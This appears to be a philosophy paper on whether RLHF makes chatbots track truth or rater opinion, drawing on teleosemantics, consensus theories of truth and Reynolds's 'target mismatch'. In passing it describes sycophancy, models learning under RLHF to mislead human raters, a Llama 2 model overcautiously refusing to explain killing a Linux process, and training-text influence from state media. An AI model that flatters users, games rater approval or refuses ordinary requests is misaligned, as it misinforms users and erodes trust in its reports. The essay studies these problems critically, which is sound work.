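Not every rater error has this effect. If raters occasionally click the wrong button, their slips have no pattern for a model to learn, and the true reply is still the best way to earn approval. Shared misconceptions are different, because a model can learn from its training text what people tend to get wrong.

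Coelho Mollo and Millière mention worries about the determinacy of content only in a footnote, where they call them misguided. They see theories of content as scientific theories whose purpose is to explain. This is reasonable for the frog, because a biologist can explain the snap without choosing between "food" and "small, dark, moving thing". It is less convincing for the chatbot, because a model that tracks truth would behave differently from one that tracks opinion. If believers had trained them, the first would answer the question about the brain with Reply A and the second with Reply B. Their argument also concludes that Reply B is a failure of function, which depends on whether the model's function is to track truth or opinion.

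### Ways to settle the function

The main teleosemantic theories each have an answer to the frog problem, and a defender of truth-tracking could try to use any of them.

Ruth Millikan starts from the consumer of a signal, which is whatever uses it. The frog's digestive system can do its job only if the frog catches food, so the signal represents food, whatever the frog's eyes can tell apart. A chatbot's obvious consumers are its users. Someone who asks about a drug dose needs the true dose, and a popular wrong answer could be dangerous. But for Millikan, the consumer's success also has to help explain why the signal persists. Users' success probably helps explain this to some extent, since people tend to abandon a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong, which gives its developers a reason to change it. However, this selection is slow and coarse because it acts on whole products, and a false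 belief about the brain rarely causes enough trouble to make someone switch chatbots. Within RLHF itself, the consumers are the raters and the reward model, and a reply that only looks right serves them just as well as a correct one. So Millikan's theory provides some support for truth-tracking, especially where users quickly discover mistakes, but most of that support comes from how people use the model after training.

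Karen Neander gives the opposite answer about the frog. She ties content to what a system has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, and it can't tell flies from pellets, so snapping at a pellet isn't an error. This is awkward for the truth-tracking view, because a model without tools receives only text and can't distinguish a world where the myth is false from one where the myth is true but people write all the same things. It can distinguish patterns in text, such as the claims made in neurology textbooks and those made on self-help pages. That might be enough to keep it from repeating many popular errors, but responding to what textbooks typically claim is different from responding to brains. A defender could reply that people who know about uranium only from books are in much the same position. That is a good reason to doubt that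 discrimination is the right test for anything learned from testimony, but a defender who rejects Neander's test for this reason can't use her theory to support truth-tracking.

Nicholas Shea looks at what explains the success that stabilised a behaviour. In a system that learns from feedback, that success is the outcome the feedback reinforced, and a state represents whatever condition we need to mention to explain how the system achieved it. This is probably the most useful approach for chatbots, because it can yield different answers for different parts of training. Suppose raters have no opinion about a drug dose and look it up. To explain why they approved the model's reply, we have to mention that its internal state matched the real dose, because that made the reply agree with what they found. Now suppose the raters believe the ten-percent myth and don't check. Reply B won because it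 matched what they already thought, and the facts about the brain play no part in that explanation.

A model doesn't have a separate mechanism for every question. If the same internal state contributes to both kinds of reply, we have to describe its function across all of them. "Says what is true" explains the 900 successes in the example above but not the other 100, while "says what raters take to be true" covers all 1,000. But the second description doesn't explain how the model predicts the raters' verdicts. For obscure questions, it may be able to do this only by carrying information about the facts. Shea's approach therefore seems to support truth-tracking for some subjects and opinion-tracking for others, and there may be no single answer for the model as a whole.

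One could also ignore the reward and appeal to the designers' intentions. A wall clock is for telling the time because somebody made it for that purpose, even if it has never worked properly. Developers often say they want truthful chatbots, and they instruct their raters accordingly. So perhaps the model's function is to track the truth, and the raters' misconceptions are like faults in a factory. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept part of this. They say AI systems undergo selection at least as much as other human artefacts do, because designing them involves many choices. They also allow a model's content to depend on humans for its origin, as long as it doesn't depend on someone interpreting the outputs afterwards.

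But developers' intentions can't give the model a truth-directed function on their own. An astrologer could build a machine to predict earthquakes, and its flashing lights would still carry no information about earthquakes. Developers also want several things at once, including a chatbot that people enjoy and come back to. And an intention about the whole product doesn't determine what any particular internal state is for. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak notes that engineers also choose the internal states of simple industrial controllers for guiding successful behaviour, and that a human judges the success there just as with language models. The designers' intentions do give us a standard by which Reply B is a failure, but that standard is the designers' own and would be the same however they had trained the model.

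### Raters who check the facts

The best evidence for a truth-tracking function would come from training in which raters looked things up and changed their minds. The table compares this kind of training with other situations.

| Situation in training | Reply that earns more | What this fits |
|---|---|---|
| Raters already know the fact | The true one | Tracking truth or tracking opinion |
| Raters share a misconception and don't check | The false one | Tracking opinion only |
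| Raters share a misconception, check and change their minds | The true one | Tracking truth, but not tracking what raters thought beforehand |
| Raters check, but the source is wrong | The false one | Tracking what raters conclude from a check |

If the developers pay their raters to check every answer, the raters might find a good source for 80 of the 100 questions about popular misconceptions and switch to the true reply. For the other 20, they might find nothing useful or a source that repeats the error. A model that always says what is true would then give the preferred reply 980 times out of 1,000. A model that says what the raters believed before checking, which did better without the checks, would give it only 920 times because the raters changed their minds on 80 questions.

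A model that says whatever raters will conclude after checking would still give the preferred reply all 1,000 times. Checking therefore brings approval closer to truth but doesn't make them the same. The remaining difference is much less of a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, because a model will usually need information about a drug's dose to predict what raters will find when they look it up. In Shea's terms, the fact about the dose explains the model's success, because it explains both what the raters found and why the model's reply agreed with it.

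The example of the judges also needs more detail here. Judges who rank replies "based solely on" truth, like any raters told to reward accuracy, can only go by what they believe is true. The example works more or less as intended if the judges are experts or check carefully, but a statement that the developers used RLHF doesn't show whether their raters met either condition. We would need to know how the raters reached their verdicts and how often they were wrong in the same way, which is partly an empirical question.

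Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that models may have "alien" contents, which don't match human concepts because the models' training was so unlike human learning. A state could then track something between truth and opinion, such as what a rater with five minutes and a search engine would accept. Such a state would count as successful whenever it led to an answer that survived the search, whether true or false. It would be world-involving in a sense, because what people find in a search depends partly on the facts, but its standard wouldn't be truth.

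A model's function does not determine whether its assertions are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match a trained model's exactly. They hold that its states would have no content, because nothing selected them for anything. If history matters this much, two labs could produce identical models with different functions by training one on the verdicts of careful checkers and the other on the opinions of people who believe a popular falsehood. If both models then repeated that falsehood to a user, the first would have malfunctioned and the second would have worked as its training selected it to. The sentence would still be equally false in both cases, and the user equally misinformed.

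### Honesty as a goal of RLHF

Coelho Mollo also co-wrote a much less optimistic paper about RLHF, *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, with Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and others (2025). They criticise honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness as goals for training on human or AI feedback, arguing that these goals are in tension and that feedback methods capture the complexity of human values poorly. They also describe a trade-off between making a system user-friendly and avoiding deception, and they want developers to treat RLHF as only one part of a broader approach to safety that includes institutions and processes.

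This is consistent with the argument about functions. Training could give a model the function of producing accurate answers even if the model performs it badly, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. The revised argument also applies only where raters used accuracy as a criterion, so it doesn't depend on RLHF making models honest in general.

How well the two papers fit together depends on why RLHF falls short. If feedback is too weak or noisy to make a model accurate, the model can still have the truth-directed function, just as the alarm keeps its function despite false alarms. But if raters reward friendly or confident falsehoods, training selects for something other than accuracy in those cases, and the third step of the argument fails there. The trade-off between user-friendliness and deception looks like the second kind of problem. If Reply B wins because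 raters find its tips on unlocking hidden mental powers more appealing, we can't explain its success by saying that the model's internal states carried accurate information about the brain.

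## The view that feedback settles what is correct

Cases where raters approve of falsehoods are a problem for the argument that approval training gives a model a truth-directed function. One could avoid the problem by denying that truth and approval can differ. If approval from the right people makes a chatbot's answer correct, then raters who prefer Reply B haven't misled the model, because their preference helps determine which answer is correct. Arai and Tsugawa come close to this view. They defend a consensus theory of truth for conversational models, on which truth depends on what a community of language users accepts, and they base the correctness of a model's replies on the feedback people give it.

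### Rainbow-coloured apples

Arai and Tsugawa argue that a text-only model has contact with the world only through its training text, the ratings in RLHF, and what users type during a conversation. People can alter all three at will. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe it. If raters kept marking down its ethical replies, it would probably start giving unethical ones. Because nothing guarantees that the model will continue to correspond to the world, Arai and Tsugawa conclude that correspondence is the wrong standard for it.

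They also use a more general argument from the pragmatist tradition of Charles Peirce. To check whether our beliefs correspond to the world, we would have to step outside all of them and compare the two. Nobody can do this, so correspondence gives us no guidance about what to believe. But people can make claims in public and respond to each other's claims. Conversational models take part in this, because people prompt them and rate what they produce. Arai and Tsugawa extend the point to training in which models rate each other's replies without a human present.

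Arai and Tsugawa take their theory of meaning from Robert Brandom's inferentialism. Brandom begins with what follows from what, whereas many theories of meaning begin with what words stand for. Someone who understands "apple" knows that if something is an apple, it is a fruit. Someone who understands colour words knows that "This apple is green" rules out "This apple is red". Brandom calls these material inferences, because they depend on the content of ordinary words and not on logical form. People infer "I can buy this twenty-dollar paperback" from "I have twenty dollars" without adding a premise about whether the shop is open. Arai and Tsugawa think inferentialism suits language models because a model learns many patterns like this from text, although nobody programs any logic into it.

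The other half of Brandom's theory is social. Speakers keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to, like players keeping score. If Ana says the apple in her bag is red, Ben can hold her to the consequence that it isn't green, and he can ask how she knows it is red. If she has no answer, he stops treating her as entitled to the claim. Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback in RLHF as a sanction within this kind of practice.

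They also adopt Brandom's account of the word "true", which is hard to reconcile with a consensus theory. On this account, calling a claim true is a way of endorsing it. Someone who says "It is true that apples are red" is committed only to apples being red, and that commitment doesn't involve a community or its feedback. So someone can accept everything Brandom says about "true" without accepting a consensus theory.

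### Appropriate text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant (2025) reaches a related conclusion by treating a language model as a model in the scientific sense, like a city map or the equations for a pendulum. A tourist who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. Ruyant infers that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents, and that its makers can set these norms. The makers of a language model set them when they filter its training text for quality, partly by similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and when they fine-tune the model to be a helpful assistant.

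According to Ruyant, the finished model represents a class of appropriate text, not the world. If it completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for an English word, not a kind of astronomical object. Like Mallory, he treats a chat as make-believe, in which the user imagines how a conversation would go if it followed the norms of the model's makers. On his view, false replies are not a defect in the model, because its purpose is not to describe the world.

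One of Ruyant's reasons is that models process fragments of words, and a fragment of the word "planet" doesn't stand for part of a planet. This isn't very persuasive, because letters don't stand for parts of planets either, yet people can use them to write about planets. Grindrod (2025), in *Modelling language using Large Language Models*, argues that language models can instead serve as scientific models of public languages, understood as social entities outside any one speaker's head. Ruyant doubts this for fine-tuned chatbots, since their makers have deliberately biased them towards certain uses.

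Neither proposal implies that approved text is true. "Apples are red" and "Apples are rainbow-coloured" are both good English. In a discussion of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, "two plus two equals five" may be the right thing to write. Ruyant doesn't even treat approval as settling what is appropriate. He includes facts among the constraints on appropriate text and allows that a model may misrepresent the class its makers had in mind. If a company wants its assistant to be accurate, it has set a norm, and its own raters can be wrong about whether an answer meets it.

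Ruyant also points out that fictional text can become actual text. An engineer's imagined bridge becomes a real one when somebody builds it, and a chatbot's paragraph becomes a real claim when a journalist puts it in an article. Readers can then judge the claim as they would the rest of the article.

Social constructionists about truth emphasise how many people shape a model's answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from internet text that included pages linked from Reddit, and then from rankings by about 40 English-speaking contractors, who disagreed with each other a fair amount. On a constructionist view, these people and the company together make what counts as true in such a system. This view helps explain why a model gives one answer and not another, and helps us notice whose opinions the process left out. But juries also reach verdicts through a social process and sometimes convict the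 wrong person, so explaining how an answer came about doesn't settle whether it is right.

### Changing the raters

The example of the rainbow-coloured apples works only because readers can see that the model has gone wrong. Arai and Tsugawa themselves say that humans can easily distort the truths that reach a model, but talk of distortion makes little sense unless there was a truth to distort. If people can tamper with a source, we have a reason not to rely on it. That doesn't show that there is nothing for the source to be right about, just as bending the needle of a fuel gauge doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank.

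A defender could answer that the model is wrong because English speakers in general agree about apples, whatever its training text contained. But this shifts authority from the raters to a larger group, which can also be mistaken. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes an imaginary chatbot from 1543, LatGPT, trained largely on church text. Asked about Copernicus, it might sincerely answer that heliocentrism is false because the Pope has said so. That answer would match the consensus of its time and still be false, because the Earth goes round the Sun.

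Another problem with this view is that replacing raters could change what is correct. Imagine that 22 of a lab's 40 raters approve the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, and 18 approve the correction. Three of the 22 resign, and the lab replaces them with neuroscience students who know the claim is false. The majority now favors the correction, 21 to 19, but how much of their brains people use has not changed.

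A defender of this view could reply that the myth was true for the old pool of contractors and is false for the new one. But then two chatbots trained on different pools could give opposite answers about the brain and both be right. A user who consulted both would learn what each pool likes, but still wouldn't know whether to pay for a course on unlocking hidden mental powers.

It is also unclear how the theory applies to facts about approval. "Most of the raters prefer Reply B" is a claim, and something has to make it true. If the number of raters who chose Reply B makes it true, whether or not anybody approves of the claim, approval doesn't settle everything. We would then need a reason why facts about raters' choices are independent of approval when facts about brains aren't. If a second vote has to make the claim true, a claim about the result of that vote needs a third, and so on.

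The best consensus theories avoid most of these problems by idealising the conditions of agreement. Peirce connected truth with what people would believe if they could pursue their inquiries as far as necessary, and Jürgen Habermas connected it with what they would agree on in a discussion free of coercion. Forty contractors or the whole of sixteenth-century Europe can be wrong by this standard. It may still not cover every truth. A certain tree presumably had a definite number of apples on a certain morning in 1743, although no amount of inquiry could now recover that number.

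But idealising also removes the special connection with RLHF. Raters' preferences after a few minutes are at best evidence of what an ideal inquiry would conclude. And the obvious reason ideal inquirers would agree that apples aren't rainbow-coloured is that they would look at some apples.

### What makes raters a community

In Brandom's own theory, a community's judgment doesn't settle what is correct. He distinguishes normative attitudes (what people take to be correct) from normative statuses (what is correct). Ben may treat Ana as entitled to her claim about the apple when she isn't. Any participant can think that everyone else is mistaken, and no perspective, including the group's, is immune from being judged mistaken.

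Inferentialists can also distinguish a claim from the claim that raters approve of it. For them, two claims differ in content if something rules out one but not the other. Compare "People use only a tenth of their brains" with "Raters approve of the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains". Brain scans that show activity everywhere rule out the first claim but not the second. A show of hands among raters might do the reverse.

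Arai and Tsugawa know that Brandom resists reducing norms to behaviour. They reply with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between external and internal views of the same practice. A visitor watching a road junction can record that cars stop when the light is red, while the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. Similarly, RLHF could look from outside like numbers changing other numbers and still be a practice with norms for those inside it.

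This may well explain how norms can exist in a physical world, but it doesn't show that the norm in RLHF is "say what raters choose". When a lab tells its raters to reward accuracy, a rater who believes the ten-percent myth and picks Reply B is trying to follow the instruction but gets it wrong. If raters' choices settled what is correct, no rater could make this mistake, and the instruction would be pointless. So the internal view that Arai and Tsugawa appeal to includes a standard beyond the raters' choices.

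Raters also don't do much of what Brandom's speakers do. They usually can't ask the model how it knows something and then adjust their view of what it is entitled to say, and they may never talk to each other. They can also choose a reply without endorsing it. Given the replies "Apples are rainbow-coloured" and "Apples are transparent", a rater with no option for a tie has to choose one. The reward model has the same limitation. Only the gap between two scores matters, so no particular score marks where a reply becomes correct. A lab could instead ask raters to label each reply "correct" or "incorrect", but it would again be asking them to apply a standard.

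In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track linguistic norms and adapt to them, from norm-responsibility, the capacity to own one's commitments and be accountable for them. He argues that language models have a sophisticated form of the first but none of the second, and he worries that confusing the two will let developers and deployers avoid answering for harm. The consensus theory makes this confusion easier because it treats a model's adjustment to feedback as though the model had accepted a correction.

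Agreement within a community about how to use words helps to fix what a sentence claims. If English speakers had used the word "red" for the colour of grass, "Apples are red" would have meant something else. Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished this agreement in language from agreement in opinions, which is a matter of who thinks the claim is true. Much of the appeal of consensus theories probably comes from how easy it is to slide from the first kind of agreement to the second.

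### Friction with the world

Arai and Tsugawa describe language models with a phrase from John McDowell, "frictionless spinning in a void". McDowell used it to criticize theories on which only a belief can justify another belief, so that the world causes beliefs but never justifies them. He thought that such a system of beliefs could be completely coherent and still not be about anything. His solution was that experience can show people how things are. Someone who sees that an apple is red therefore has a reason to believe it is red.

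If McDowell is right and text-only models are in this condition, we should conclude that their outputs aren't claims about apples at all. Consensus wouldn't help, because adding more parties that aren't constrained by the world doesn't add any constraint. This is clearest when models rate each other, since two models could agree forever that apples are rainbow-coloured without either encountering an apple.

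The best reply is that human raters do have eyes. When a rater who has seen many apples marks down the rainbow-coloured ones, the world affects the model through her, as in the chain of testimony that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. This seems right. It also gives up the premise that models have no real contact with the world, and it makes the rater's verdict valuable for a different reason. Her approval matters because it depends on apples, and when it depends on something else, such as a pleasant tone, it no longer supplies any friction. (Many current models also accept images and use search tools, which Arai and Tsugawa mostly leave aside.)

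The philosopher Huw Price has raised a similar problem without relying on McDowell's theory of experience. He was arguing with Richard Rorty, who thought speakers need no standard beyond justifying their claims to their peers. Price presented the original version of "Truth as Convenient Friction" at a workshop with Rorty in 1999 (Price 2026). In that paper he asks what speech would be like if people criticised each other only for being insincere or for lacking good reasons. Two people who disagreed could each be sincere and have good reasons, and there would be nothing left to argue about. In real conversations, people who disagree assume that at least one of them is mistaken, which gives them a motive to keep looking for the answer. Price thinks a standard of truth supplies this friction.

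A rater who knows the ten-percent claim is a myth may find herself outvoted. If consensus settles what is correct, the vote ends the dispute. She can't say the majority has made a mistake, which she would need to do to change their minds. Price's point is particularly awkward for Arai and Tsugawa because they cite him as an ally and he shares their doubt that language mirrors reality.

Price also distinguishes two notions of representation, which Leighton applies to language models. An e-representation tracks its environment, as a fuel gauge tracks the fuel in a tank, while an i-representation has a role in inference. The model with the altered training text might do well by the second standard. It could infer that a rainbow-coloured apple is a fruit, that it isn't plain green, and that a child would need several crayons to draw it. But nobody could learn from these inferences what colour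 apples are. Leighton thinks that language models clearly have inferential competence. He argues that whether their outputs also represent the environment depends on whether people's use of them is enough, or whether further conditions such as intentions or proper functions are necessary.

A defender of consensus could point out that people call many claims true, such as those of arithmetic and ethics, even though there might be no environment for them to track. This is a fair reply, and Price would agree with it. So we can't reject the consensus theory for every subject just because it works badly for claims about apples and brains.

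### Where responses help to settle the truth

For some subjects, how people react is part of what makes a claim true. Jokes are the usual example:

x is funny if and only if suitable people in suitable conditions would be amused by x.

Philosophers call matters like humour response-dependent, meaning that whether a joke is funny depends on how people respond to it. It would be strange to insist that a joke was extremely funny even though nobody with a sense of humour could ever find it so, but much less strange to insist that a number was prime even though nobody could ever prove it.

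A formula of this kind isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't settle which side explains the other. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Either way, the gods love all and only the pious acts. A number is prime if and only if a flawless mathematician with unlimited time would judge it to be prime, but she would judge it prime because it is, whereas a joke seems to be funny at least partly because people are disposed to laugh at it.

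We also have to describe the "suitable" people and conditions without relying on the answer. If suitable people are simply those who get the answer right, the formula fits every subject, including the mass of the Moon, and is uninformative. For jokes, we might say that suitable people understand the language, get the references, aren't grieving and haven't heard the joke ten times that day. The description also can't be "whoever the lab employs", because a chatbot's jokes wouldn't stop being funny if the lab replaced all its raters with people who never laugh.

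Colour is another common example. On one traditional view, an apple is red if and only if it would look red to people with normal colour vision in daylight. So the example of the rainbow-coloured apples may already involve facts about human responses. Even so, ratings wouldn't settle what colour the apples are, because the relevant response is how apples look to people who see them, and a rater is responding to the sentence "Apples are red".

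For matters of taste, there may be no single group of suitable people. If Ana says liquorice is tasty and Ben says it isn't, they seem to disagree without either being at fault. One proposal is that each claim implicitly refers to the speaker's own standards. In *Relativism, Assertion and Disagreement in Matters of Taste*, Buekens (2009) objects that such proposals neglect how people use these sentences to express themselves, and he denies that there can be faultless disagreement. A chatbot that calls liquorice tasty is more puzzling because it can't taste, and it isn't obvious whether the standards of its raters, its user or most people should apply.

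Truth itself might be a different thing for different subjects, as Crispin Wright's "alethic pluralism" allows. Price (2022), in *Global expressivism and alethic pluralism*, argues that Wright's own view counts as a kind of expressivism on many topics, but that Wright never seems to consider an expressivist account of truth itself. Someone judging a chatbot mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute. We can keep the ordinary schema for truth, on which "The joke is funny" is true if and only if the joke is funny, and say that being funny, rather than being true, is what depends on people's responses.

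### A date, a letter and a moral verdict

A user asks a chatbot when the Titanic sank. The ship hit the iceberg late on 14 April 1912 and sank early the next morning, so the answer is 15 April. Raters might well half-remember the 14th and prefer a reply that gives that date. People's agreement helps determine what "15 April" means, because the calendar is a human convention, but given that meaning, the date is determined by when the ship sank. A careful rater who looks up the date and approves the right reply does so because it is right.

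The user pastes in a letter to a colleague that reads, "I need your figures by Friday. I shouldn't have to ask twice." He asks whether it sounds rude, and the chatbot says it sounds direct but friendly. Here people's reactions do settle the question, or most of it. Roughly, a letter sounds rude if and only if suitable readers, in suitable conditions, would find it rude. The consensus theory is most plausible in cases like this.

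Even so, the raters may be the wrong people to judge the letter. Suitable readers know roughly what its recipient knows, such as how the office usually communicates and whether the writer is her boss. Perhaps 16 of 20 people from the same office would find the letter rude, while 75 of 100 raters from elsewhere prefer the chatbot's reply that calls it friendly. The reply would then be false because of how suitable readers react to the letter.

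Raters may also be judging under the wrong conditions. A contractor with many more comparisons to finish may skim the letter, and she won't have to work with its author. Most importantly, she is comparing two replies about the letter, so she might find the letter rude and still prefer the reassuring reply because it seems kinder to the user. To find out whether the letter sounds rude, the lab would do better to show only the letter to people in the recipient's position and ask how they would feel on receiving it. That would still measure human reactions, but very different ones from raters' preferences between replies.

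Chatbots are known to tend toward reassurance. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy, meaning that a model does too much to protect the user's desired self-image. They note that earlier tests counted only agreement with beliefs that the user had stated and researchers could compare with a known answer. The man with the letter hopes to hear that he isn't a rude person, but he hasn't stated any belief.

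It can be hard to tell sycophancy from good judgment in such cases. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) observe in *BASIL* that tests that require an objective right answer have limited use for subjective or uncertain tasks, and that changing an answer can be a rational response to new information. Suppose the user adds that everyone in his office writes like this. The chatbot should become more confident that the letter is fine, because it has learned something about the suitable readers. If he adds instead that he spent an hour on the letter and is proud of it, the chatbot has learned nothing relevant. A rater who is also supposed to be nice to the user might reward a change of answer in either case.

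Philosophers disagree about whether a moral verdict is correct because people would approve of it, or people approve of it because it is correct. Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that she read her sister's diary out of worry for her and asks whether that was wrong, and the chatbot says she did nothing wrong. A moral realist would say that any sensible person who approves this answer does so because the act was permissible. Defenders of a response-dependent theory would say that an act is wrong if and only if an informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it, and that this disapproval makes it wrong. They wouldn't accept a majority of raters in place of that observer, because raters can be misinformed or partial. On either theory, large majorities have been mistaken about ethics, as in societies that approved of slavery.

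Arai and Tsugawa's second example also assumes this. They say that if raters penalised a model's ethical responses, the model would start producing unethical ones. But if the raters' feedback settled what is correct, the new responses would be the ethical ones.

There is also a practical difficulty, because each rater typically sees one conversation. If the sister later asks the same chatbot whether it is wrong to read someone's diary out of worry, and makes clear how hurt she is, the chatbot may say yes. Raters might approve both answers, since each is considerate towards the person asking. An impartial observer would want to hear from both sisters before reacting.

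## The view that the model tracks one target and is judged against another

Arai and Tsugawa treat raters' feedback as the standard for a model's replies, and Coelho Mollo and Millière treat it as a way to direct the model toward the truth. Reynolds, in an August 2026 preprint, treats it as a source of facts about raters. He doesn't dispute that a model's internal states can have content or that its words can refer to things. But developers could have trained such a model to please people, and people could still judge its answers by the facts.

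### Two targets

A target is whatever an output is measured against. During RLHF, the reward model measures replies against raters' preferences. A user who wants to know about the brain would measure the reply against the brain, though she may not be able to. Reynolds points out that RLHF can tie a model's behaviour very closely to what raters approve. In the resulting failure, which he calls target mismatch, the policy follows the raters accurately, but people assess its assertions against an object-level target, such as the brain.

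Suppose a user writes, "I know we only use 10% of our brains, so how do I unlock the rest?" and raters usually prefer replies that go along with what the user believes. A policy that has learned this pattern will give Reply B, correctly predicting what the raters prefer. Reynolds considers sycophancy the clearest case of target mismatch because the system accurately tracks the wrong target. Similarly, if a driver enters the wrong postcode, a sat-nav can follow the best route to the wrong house, and better route-finding would not correct the destination.

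Some failures of RLHF seem to occur because the model tracks raters' approval poorly. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) uses a similar phrase, "objective mismatch", for problems that arise when the parts of the training process don't fit together. One of its examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, confusing a computer program with a living creature. Presumably few raters wanted that refusal, so a policy that tracked raters more accurately would be less likely to give it. But more accurate tracking makes sycophancy worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which training raised human approval substantially but barely raised correctness, which is what we would expect if the two targets had diverged.

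In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau also argues that a model's words can refer successfully while its statements are false or unstable. Poibeau then turns to Brandom's ideas about commitment and accountability, whereas Reynolds examines how a fact can reach an output.

### One sentence, two routes

Reynolds compares two ways of arriving at the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead."

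A laboratory technician runs an assay to measure how much lead the sample contains. She regularly tests the instrument on standards of known lead content, adjusts it when its readings drift, and keeps a log. The reading goes into a database, where a clinician finds it and tells the patient. Only the clinician asserts anything, but the reading, the log and the database make her assertion possible and give people ways to discover if it is wrong.

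A language model without tools can produce the same sentence because numbers like 3.2 are common in laboratory reports. If the sample happens to contain 3.2 mg, the model's sentence is as true as the clinician's. But if the sample had contained 4.1 mg, the clinician would have said 4.1 and the model would still have written 3.2. Both sentences have the same truth conditions because both are about how much lead the sample contains, but the lead influenced only the clinician's sentence.

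Reynolds describes this difference in terms of answerability. An output is answerable to a target to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the system produces, or what people later accept, correct or withdraw. Answerability comes in degrees. For example, a figure copied from yesterday's database depends on a real measurement, but not on anything that has happened to the sample since.

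It also depends on more than the model. Reynolds assesses an "arrangement", meaning the model together with any prompts, records, tools, sensors and reviewers that can affect its output on a given task. If the clinician checks the model's figure against an assay before telling anyone, the same words from the same model become much more answerable to the actual lead level.

Reynolds's diagnosis differs from DeVilling's charge of structural indifference. For Reynolds, the trouble with the unaided model is that the relevant facts cannot affect its output. Connecting it to an assay could fix that without first making the model care about the truth. This seems right for the lead sample, but an assay may not be enough if training has rewarded the model for giving reassuring numbers.

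### What a model inherits from its text

Reynolds describes how people have corrected thermometer readings, calibration standards, estimates of normal body temperature and their own sense of feeling hot against one another over time. A model trained on the resulting medical writing can give a sensible threshold for fever because people found and corrected earlier errors. He calls this derivative answerability.

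But the model can't work out from that writing whether a particular child has a fever tonight. If a parent types in a reading of 39.2°C, the child's temperature can affect the answer. This is live answerability, which requires that new facts can still affect what is said. The printed encyclopedia from 1990 had plenty of derivative answerability when it was published, but it has never had live answerability.

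Derivative answerability can be enough for stable subjects that many people have written about. Reynolds expects it to preserve general patterns better than particulars such as exact quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. So a model might correctly explain how to treat a fever but cite an article that doesn't exist. Such errors are especially unfortunate because readers use those particulars to check the rest.

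Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, the model may still track one target and be judged against another. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. They argue that his words can still refer to things outside the chamber. Reynolds doesn't dispute this, but Izzy can check what he reads only against other things he reads or works out. If everything on the screen repeats the same error, he has no way to discover it.

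Text can also strongly influence a model without passing on corrections based on the facts. The editors of a state newspaper might raise any harvest figure that falls short of the official plan, while the staff of a statistical yearbook revise their figures after weighing the grain again. Both staffs work hard, but the newspaper's editors move its figures toward the plan rather than the harvest. A model trained on the newspaper would inherit its figures and its confident tone. It would have very little answerability to the harvest, even if every article began as a report about real fields.

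Reynolds makes this point about propaganda in general. Derivative answerability requires that the effects of corrections against the relevant target survive in the text and then through training. It isn't enough for the model to have learned from text about a subject, because the strongest pressure on the writers may have come from their audience or their party.

There is good evidence that state-controlled text influences models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model, on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After training on as few as 6,400 of these documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. They also found that 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection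 of training text, matched such media (1.64% of the total).

These results measure how favourable the answers were, and a favourable answer can be true. So they show that the text influenced the answers, but not how well the facts constrained them. Measuring that would require comparing individual claims with independent records.

### Two raters and a date

Reynolds reserves "corrective control" for something stronger than answerability. An arrangement has it only if it can detect and repair a new error through a route that is now open. He divides this capacity into five features, which can help us see what a rater contributes.

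Suppose two raters must each choose between a reply that says the Titanic sank on 14 April and one that gives the correct date, 15 April. The first rater looks up the date. The second relies on her memory and thinks it was the 14th.

| Feature | Rater who looks up the date | Rater who relies on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Target access: the relevant fact can reach the arrangement | The date reaches her through records of the sinking | The date reaches her only through what she remembers |
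| Detectability: the arrangement can register a mismatch | She sees that one reply disagrees with the records | The wrong date fits her memory, so she notices no error in it |
| Independence: the check doesn't just repeat the original error | Good, unless her source contains the same mistake | Poor, if she and the model picked up the same confusion |
| Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response | She knows the date is wrong, but her choice doesn't record this | She blames the wrong reply |
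| Effective uptake: the mismatch can lead to a timely improvement | Training can make the right date more likely | Training can make the wrong date more likely |

A checker can be accurate without being independent of the model, so a lack of independence is easy to overlook. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false. One checker approves all of them. Another catches 90 of the false answers but also rejects 90 of the true ones. Both checkers are right 900 times, or 90% of the time, but the first never corrects anything. Reynolds therefore proposes measuring how often a checker repeats the error when the model is wrong, and how often it interferes with correct answers. A rater who looked up the date by asking another chatbot might do badly on the first measure.

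Attribution is weak even for the careful rater, because the training data include her choice but not her reason. The reward model might learn the reason from many similar comparisons, but a lab could make the signal clearer by asking her to mark the error.

Uptake depends on what happens to her judgment afterwards. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the readings have drifted, but everyone ignores its alerts, so nothing is corrected. A lab that discarded every comparison on which its raters disagreed could similarly waste the work of a careful minority.

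All five features also have to belong to one connected route. A company's fact-checkers, however good, don't improve the training signal if its raters never see their findings. Looking things up mainly helps with the first three features. How much it helps with attribution and uptake depends largely on the lab.

Even when the whole route works, it corrects the policy only during training. Afterwards, the user benefits from past corrections, but no rater is there to find new errors. Training with automatic checks has the same limit. A user can sometimes supply the missing check. If she points out the right date and the model revises its answer, the arrangement has corrective control for that conversation. Unless something stores the correction, the next user may get the wrong date again.

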